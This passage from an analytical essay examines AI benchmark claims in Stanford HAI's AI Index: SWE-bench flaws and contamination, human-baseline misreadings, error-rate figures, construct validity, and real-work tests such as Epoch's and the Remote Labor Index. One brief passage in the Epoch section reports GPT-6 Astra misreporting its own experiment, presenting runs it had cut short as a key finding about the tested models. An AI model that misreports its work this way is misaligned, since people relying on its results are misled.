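To show the effect, Stanford HAI compared these models with GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 50.6%, the early version o1-preview scored 73.3% and the full o1 scored 77.3%. Together with the scores for GPT-4 and o3, these figures divide the gain into four steps:

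| Step on GPQA Diamond | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 22.7 |
| o1-preview to o1 | 4.0 |
| o1 to o3 | 10.4 |

About three-quarters of the 48.9-point gain on GPQA, or 37.1 points, came after OpenAI switched to reasoning models. This share probably overstates the effect of the new method, because the models may have differed in other ways and GPT-4o was only one company's non-reasoning model. If another developer's non-reasoning model did better on GPQA in 2024, less of the year's gain depended on the new method.

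The benefit was also uneven. From GPT-4o to o1, scores rose by 65.1 points on AIME and 34.5 on MATH, but only 2.8 on MMLU. MMLU had less room for improvement, since GPT-4o already scored 88%, and many of its questions depend more on knowledge than on long calculation. GPQA and SWE-bench problems take several steps to solve, so scores on these tests benefited particularly in a year when developers learned to make models reason for longer.

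These gains came with higher prices and slower responses. For o1, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $60 per million output tokens, six times the price of GPT-4o. An answer from o1 costs more than six times as much if the model also writes more to reach it. GPT-4o took 0.72 seconds on average to begin responding and o1 took 29.7 seconds, about 40 times as long. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the web summary of the chapter, puts the difference at 30 times.

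A reasoning model's score also depends on how much the tester spends. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 limit and 87.5% when OpenAI went over it. The 2025 edition gives no cost for o3's results on GPQA or SWE-bench.

### The o3 preview

Two of the three end scores also came from o3, which the public could not yet use. OpenAI announced it on December 20, 2024, and at first gave access only to selected researchers and developers for safety testing. Excluding o3 makes both gains smaller, though still very large. Among models generally available at the end of 2024, the best GPQA score in the 2025 edition is o1's 77.3%, which would reduce the gain from 48.9 to 38.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the next best result was 64.6%, from a system built on o1, which would reduce the gain from 67.3 to 60.2 points.

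OpenAI released o3 to the public in 2025, and later evidence suggests the December score on SWE-bench was realistic. For a review in 2026, OpenAI ran o3 64 times on the Verified problems and picked out 138 that it did not solve consistently. The other 362 make up 72.4% of the test, close to the original 71.7%. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI did not say that these 138 were the only problems o3 failed to solve consistently.

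The 2026 edition uses a score of 80.4% for the released o3 on MMMU, from tests by the company Vals AI. OpenAI reported 82.9%. Both scores are above the 78.2% that o1 had reached the year before, so no gain from the preview was later lost on this test. The 2026 edition also links to a press report that o3 had scored lower on another benchmark than OpenAI first implied.

### The three tests in 2026

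The Index still charts MMMU and GPQA Diamond, though scores on both have little room left to rise. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best MMMU score in February 2026, at 88.2%, and that two other Gemini models were less than a point behind. The best GPQA Diamond score of 2025 was 93%, or about 14 wrong answers out of 198. Each question is worth half a point, so a small lead on GPQA Diamond depends on a few questions.

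In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked engineers to examine 138 problems that were difficult for o3. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Many of the tests required details that the problem description did not mention, such as a particular name for a new function.

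The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose for their difficulty. Eighty-two problems are about 16% of the whole test, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not review the rest in the same way. Epoch AI had earlier judged Verified's error rate to be relatively low.

The other reason was contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of some of them from memory. In one case, the hidden tests for a change to the web software Django required an option called "edit_only", which the problem did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 added it after its written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced an option with that name at about that time.

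Scores on SWE-bench Verified kept rising after OpenAI stopped reporting them. On September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 was first on Vals AI's archived leaderboard for the test, with 97.0%. The next two models, run in the same simple scaffold, were within a point of it. The test is saturated by either of the Index's definitions.

A score of 97% is also hard to reconcile with 82 badly flawed problems. It leaves only 15 failures, so unless someone had repaired the tests, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the problems that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. Memory of the published solutions would explain this at least as well as an improved ability to guess what a project's developers would want, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that models had probably seen some of the problems in training, so contamination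 may have raised o3's score as well, though there is no good estimate of how much.

As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic programming tasks. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, even faster than the SWE-bench gain highlighted in the 2025 edition. OpenAI then reviewed this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so it is hard to say whether the scores are too low or too high.

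No single test has replaced SWE-bench. The 2026 edition added Terminal-Bench, in which agents carry out jobs such as setting up a server, and Vibe Code Bench, in which they build a whole web application. The best Terminal-Bench score had already risen from 20% to 77.3% in a year, while the leading model on Vibe Code Bench completed only slightly more than half of its tasks. For expert academic questions like those in GPQA, the Index now gives more prominence to Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new programming tests from scratch, because the discussions and tests that accompany real software projects were not meant to be exam questions.

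## From benchmark scores to claims about human-level AI

Most people learn of the AI Index's scores from news stories and business briefings, which often leave out the human baseline. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that performance on SWE-bench Verified had risen from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The AI Accelerator Institute, a publisher for businesses that use AI, reported a rise to "nearly 100% of the human baseline". The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) gave the same two percentages without mentioning a baseline, and so did the trade publication OODA Loop. The blog BossBlog (2026) wrote "60 percent correct", which presents a score relative to the human baseline as the share of tasks solved.

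HrimTech (2026), another blog, went furthest, adding after the percentages that AI agents "are solving the same engineering tasks that human developers face in daily work". The only evidence it gave for this claim about developers' jobs was a test score.

Governments use benchmarks too. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, note that the British government's testing framework, Inspect, includes MMLU and GPQA, and they list Article 51 of the EU's AI Act among the policies that draw on benchmarks. They worry that officials will misjudge models if they treat good and bad tests alike.

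### What rose from 60% to nearly 100%

The SWE-bench figures must be scores relative to the human baseline. Stanford HAI gave them beside the composite chart, in a passage about tests on which AI was still below that baseline. The raw scores in the same chapter are much lower: 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about 76.3% for GPT-5.1 in November, and 76.8% for the leading model in February 2026. But Stanford HAI didn't mention a baseline in the sentence that outlets copied, so it is partly to blame for the misreadings.

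Stanford HAI does not give the human baseline for SWE-bench Verified beside the chart or in its discussion of the test. The best raw scores of 2025 were between 77% and 81%, depending on the scaffold. If those were close to 100% of the baseline, the baseline was around 78% to 85%. That is odd because human developers fixed all 500 problems, so the obvious baseline is 100%. By that standard, the best models of 2025 were still about 20 points short.

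The starting figure of 60% has a separate problem that doesn't depend on the baseline. For the relative score to rise from 60% to 100%, the raw score must have grown by two-thirds, which puts the best raw score of 2024 at 46% to 49%. But in the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI gave o3's 71.7% as the best score of 2024. That would be about 90% of the same baseline, so the year's gain would be about 10 points instead of 40. Stanford HAI may have excluded o3 because the public could not use it yet, or switched to a source that runs every model in the same scaffold. Even so, the next best system in the 2025 edition, at 64.6%, would make the starting figure 80% or more.

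By September 2026, the best raw score had reached 97.0%, and the number of failures had fallen by more than four-fifths since April. Anyone who had taken April's figure of nearly 100% as a raw score would wrongly conclude that AI had made no progress on the test in between.

### The argument behind "human-level"

To get from a line on the chart to HrimTech's claim about developers' daily work, a reader has to accept three things:

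1. The scores are accurate.
2. The test measures the ability in its label.
3. A system that passes the human score has that ability at a human level.

Headlines about the pace of AI also assume that when tests saturate faster, AI is improving faster.

### How accurate the scores are

Reuel and colleagues graded 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria of good practice. Fourteen neither tested the same model several times nor reported the statistical uncertainty of their results. Seventeen had no easy way to rerun the original experiments, and four more had scripts for only some of the experiments. MMLU got the lowest score, 5.5 out of 15, while GPQA got 11.0. The team considered a score of 10 reasonably good.

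The audit assessed the tests' design, documentation and maintenance but did not check whether any published score was wrong. A missing error margin also matters much more for small differences than for large ones. On a test with 500 problems, chance alone could move a score of 77% by nearly four points either way. The ten leading models on SWE-bench Verified in the 2026 edition were only six points apart, so their exact order means little. Stanford HAI reported that rewording the prompt could change MMLU scores by 4% to 5%, more than AI's 2.5-point lead over the human baseline in the 2025 edition. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a gain of 30 or 50 points.

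Contamination is harder to dismiss because it raises scores by an unknown amount. Benchmark makers can encrypt their questions or add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. Reuel and colleagues found that only a few benchmarks did this, including GPQA. Even when a benchmark has a canary string, nobody can force developers to look for it.

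Developers can also tune a model to a particular leaderboard. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, and suggested it may have trained on test questions. Meta disputed this. Stanford HAI also described research on the Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. According to that research, companies gain an advantage if they can test several versions privately and publish the best one, and training on Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from the site.

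### The 42% error rate

Among its highlights for 2026, Stanford HAI also warned of "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations", and said that the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on a mathematics section of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K. The vertical axis of the chart beside this claim is labelled "Precision@50", which isn't an error rate. The difference matters because scores on GSM8K would mean little if 42% of its questions were faulty.

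The data come from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, who wanted to find bad questions without having experts read thousands of them. Their method starts from the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(z − θ))

Here p is the chance that a test-taker gets a question right, θ is the test-taker's ability and z is the question's difficulty. If the formula holds, a model that does well on the rest of the test should be more likely to get any given question right. When weaker models get a question right and stronger ones get it wrong, the question may be faulty. The team used this pattern to rank the questions in nine benchmarks from most to least suspicious, and gave the top 50 from each to experts. Precision@50 is the share of those 50 that the experts confirmed as faulty. It measures how well the method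 finds faulty questions, and is a poor guide to how common they are.

Stanford HAI probably got the numbers wrong as well. Each question out of 50 counts for 2%, so every percentage should be even, yet the Index's chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The numbers beside the bars in the original chart are counts of faulty questions, and Stanford HAI most likely copied them and added percent signs. Forty-two out of 50 is 84%, the maximum precision that Truong and colleagues report and that Stanford HAI quotes in the same paragraph.

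Several other figures for GSM8K appear in the paper, and they differ mainly in what counts as a fault:

| Faulty share of GSM8K | Questions covered |
|---|---|
| 84% (42 of 50) | The 50 most suspicious questions |
| About 30% | The first 100 questions, including faults in the automatic grading |
| About 10% (104 of 997) | The whole set used: 88 faults from an earlier review plus 16 new ones |
| About 5% | An estimate for the benchmark, counting errors in the questions and answers |

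Nearly all the faults among the first 100 questions were in the grading. In one case, a model that answered "$7.00" got no credit because the grader expected "$7". A better grader would fix such faults without changing the questions, so 5% to 10% is the more useful range for the test itself.

Faults of this kind usually lower AI scores, because correct answers are marked wrong. They therefore don't weaken the claim that AI has outscored people on a test, unless models have learned the wrong answers from leaked copies. But they badly distort rankings. After GSM8K's questions were revised, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second among the models compared. On a saturated test, the top models make so few real mistakes that the faulty questions can decide their order.

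### Tests and the abilities in their labels

Each line on the composite chart is labelled with an ability, with the test's name in brackets. SWE-bench Verified is labelled "autonomous software engineering". The test consists of fixing reported problems in 12 Python projects, whereas a software engineer also has to decide what to build, talk to colleagues and work with the resulting design for years. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Reuel and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem and did not try to grade it, because that would take experts in each field.

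The chart also uses the label "visual reasoning" for VQA, a test on which AI passed the human baseline years ago. Reading an analog clock is surely visual reasoning too, and in March 2026 the best model on the ClockBench test read about half the clocks correctly, compared with about 90% for people. On the composite chart's scale, that result would appear at 56%. When they misread a clock, people were typically off by three minutes and models by one to three hours. Stanford HAI reported these results in the same chapter as the composite chart.

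A test can also measure familiarity along with the ability it is meant to measure. PlanBench tests whether a system can plan a series of actions, such as stacking blocks in a given order. In a 2025 experiment that Stanford HAI described, researchers disguised the problems by scrambling the words and leaving the logic intact. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 problems in the normal version and 152 in the disguised one. LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through possible moves and ignores the meaning of words, solved 204 in both versions. About a quarter of GPT-5's success apparently depended on recognisable wording, but its score on the disguised problems is still decent evidence that it could plan.

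### Human scores and human work

An exam result is useful to an employer because people who pass the exam also share many abilities that nobody bothers to test. A chemist who scores 81% on GPQA can read a clock, ask for missing information and notice that an experiment has gone wrong. The same score doesn't guarantee that an AI system can do any of these things. So even if a test were perfect and had a fair human baseline, which many of these tests lack, we couldn't assume that a system that matches a person's score can do that person's job.

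In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tried to measure the difference directly. They gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research, and graded the results with the rubric they would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric on average.

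Few benchmarks would catch mistakes of this kind. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the tested models too little room to finish writing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. If benchmark results determined how well a model does real work, a gap that large between two models with similar index scores would be very surprising.

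One likely reason for the gap is that the models' abilities are uneven, which an average doesn't show. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject for the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, at 166 to 164, but three points behind it on software. The kind of work also matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. So the 17 points are better evidence about Epoch's own work than about which model is better at work in general.

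The Epoch results also have a bias that readers of the AI Index may recognise. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it. If testers keep removing the tasks AI has mastered, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready. In addition, a rubric describes what an employer wants, and an employee's first draft may not always meet that standard.

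A larger test, the Remote Labor Index, avoids the second problem by comparing AI with finished professional work. It consists of 240 freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in areas like architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects at the test's release, and Claude Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%. The Decoder reports the later figure as 16.1% and says the two results were eight months apart. A success rate of about one in six is far below what the composite chart would lead a reader to expect, though it is rising very quickly.

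### Faster saturation and faster progress

The Rasch formula also helps compare how quickly different tests saturate. If ability rises steadily, scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the ceiling. How long a test lasts therefore depends heavily on its starting score. Going from 66% to 90% takes 1.5 units of ability in the formula, and going from 9% to 90% takes 4.5, so at the same rate of progress a test that starts at 9% would last three times as long as one that starts at 66%.

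The next table converts some of the gains described earlier into these units. For GPQA Diamond, the calculation first subtracts the points expected from guessing.

| Test | Rise in best score | Time | Units of ability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 67.75 to 91.22 | 25 months, to 2018 | 0.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.3 to 89.5 | 10 months, to 2019 | 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% to 87.7% | 21 months, to 2024 | 1.8 |
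| MMMU | 59.4% to 78.2% | 12 months, to 2024 | 0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8% to 38.3% | About 12 months, to 2025 | 1.9 |

These rates show no clear acceleration between 2018 and 2025. The comparison is rough, because scores move more slowly on a test that mixes easy and hard questions, and the SQuAD scores measure overlap with the right answer rather than the share of answers that are correct. The comparison excludes SWE-bench because the scaffold changed along with the models. The rise on Humanity's Last Exam, the main evidence for the 2026 edition's headline, was about as fast as the rise on SQuAD 2.0 seven years earlier. The newer test is far harder, so the results show that the systems are much more capable, but not that they are improving faster.

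The Epoch Capabilities Index gives better evidence of a speed-up. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, using models tested on both old and new benchmarks to link them, so the index can keep rising after any single benchmark saturates. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini started the newer trend at about 137, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 about two years later fits it well.

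This supports the view that AI progress more than doubled in speed around the time the 2025 edition described. But the new trend is a straight line, so it doesn't support the idea that progress keeps speeding up each year. The index also has some of the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. If developers train their models for tests in general, the index will rise along with the scores.

### The case for the charts

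Many of these problems affect individual tests, but scores rose on nearly every test. Different research groups wrote the questions on images, science, mathematics and software, and used different formats and scoring rules. Leaked answers could explain the rise of one line on the chart, but are unlikely to explain the rise of eleven. The tests aren't completely independent, because the same few companies follow all of them and train models with them in mind. Even so, gains this large across so many subjects would be very hard to produce without real improvement.

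AI has also made large gains on tests designed to be hard for it. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, the best score rose from about 12% to 66.3% in the period the 2026 edition covers. In the 2025 edition, AI solved only 2% of FrontierMath problems. FrontierMath has since added a harder top tier, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 98% of it. The scores on both tests are raw, so the choice of human baseline cannot have inflated them. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the abstract puzzle test. That score does depend on a human baseline, because it compares how efficiently AI and people complete the tasks.

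OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Contamination can't explain that, because there were no published solutions to memorise. For mathematics, then, the high scores reflect an ability that works outside the test. The evidence is weaker for jobs like graphic design and research planning, where there is no answer key and Epoch's staff would still have sent the work back.
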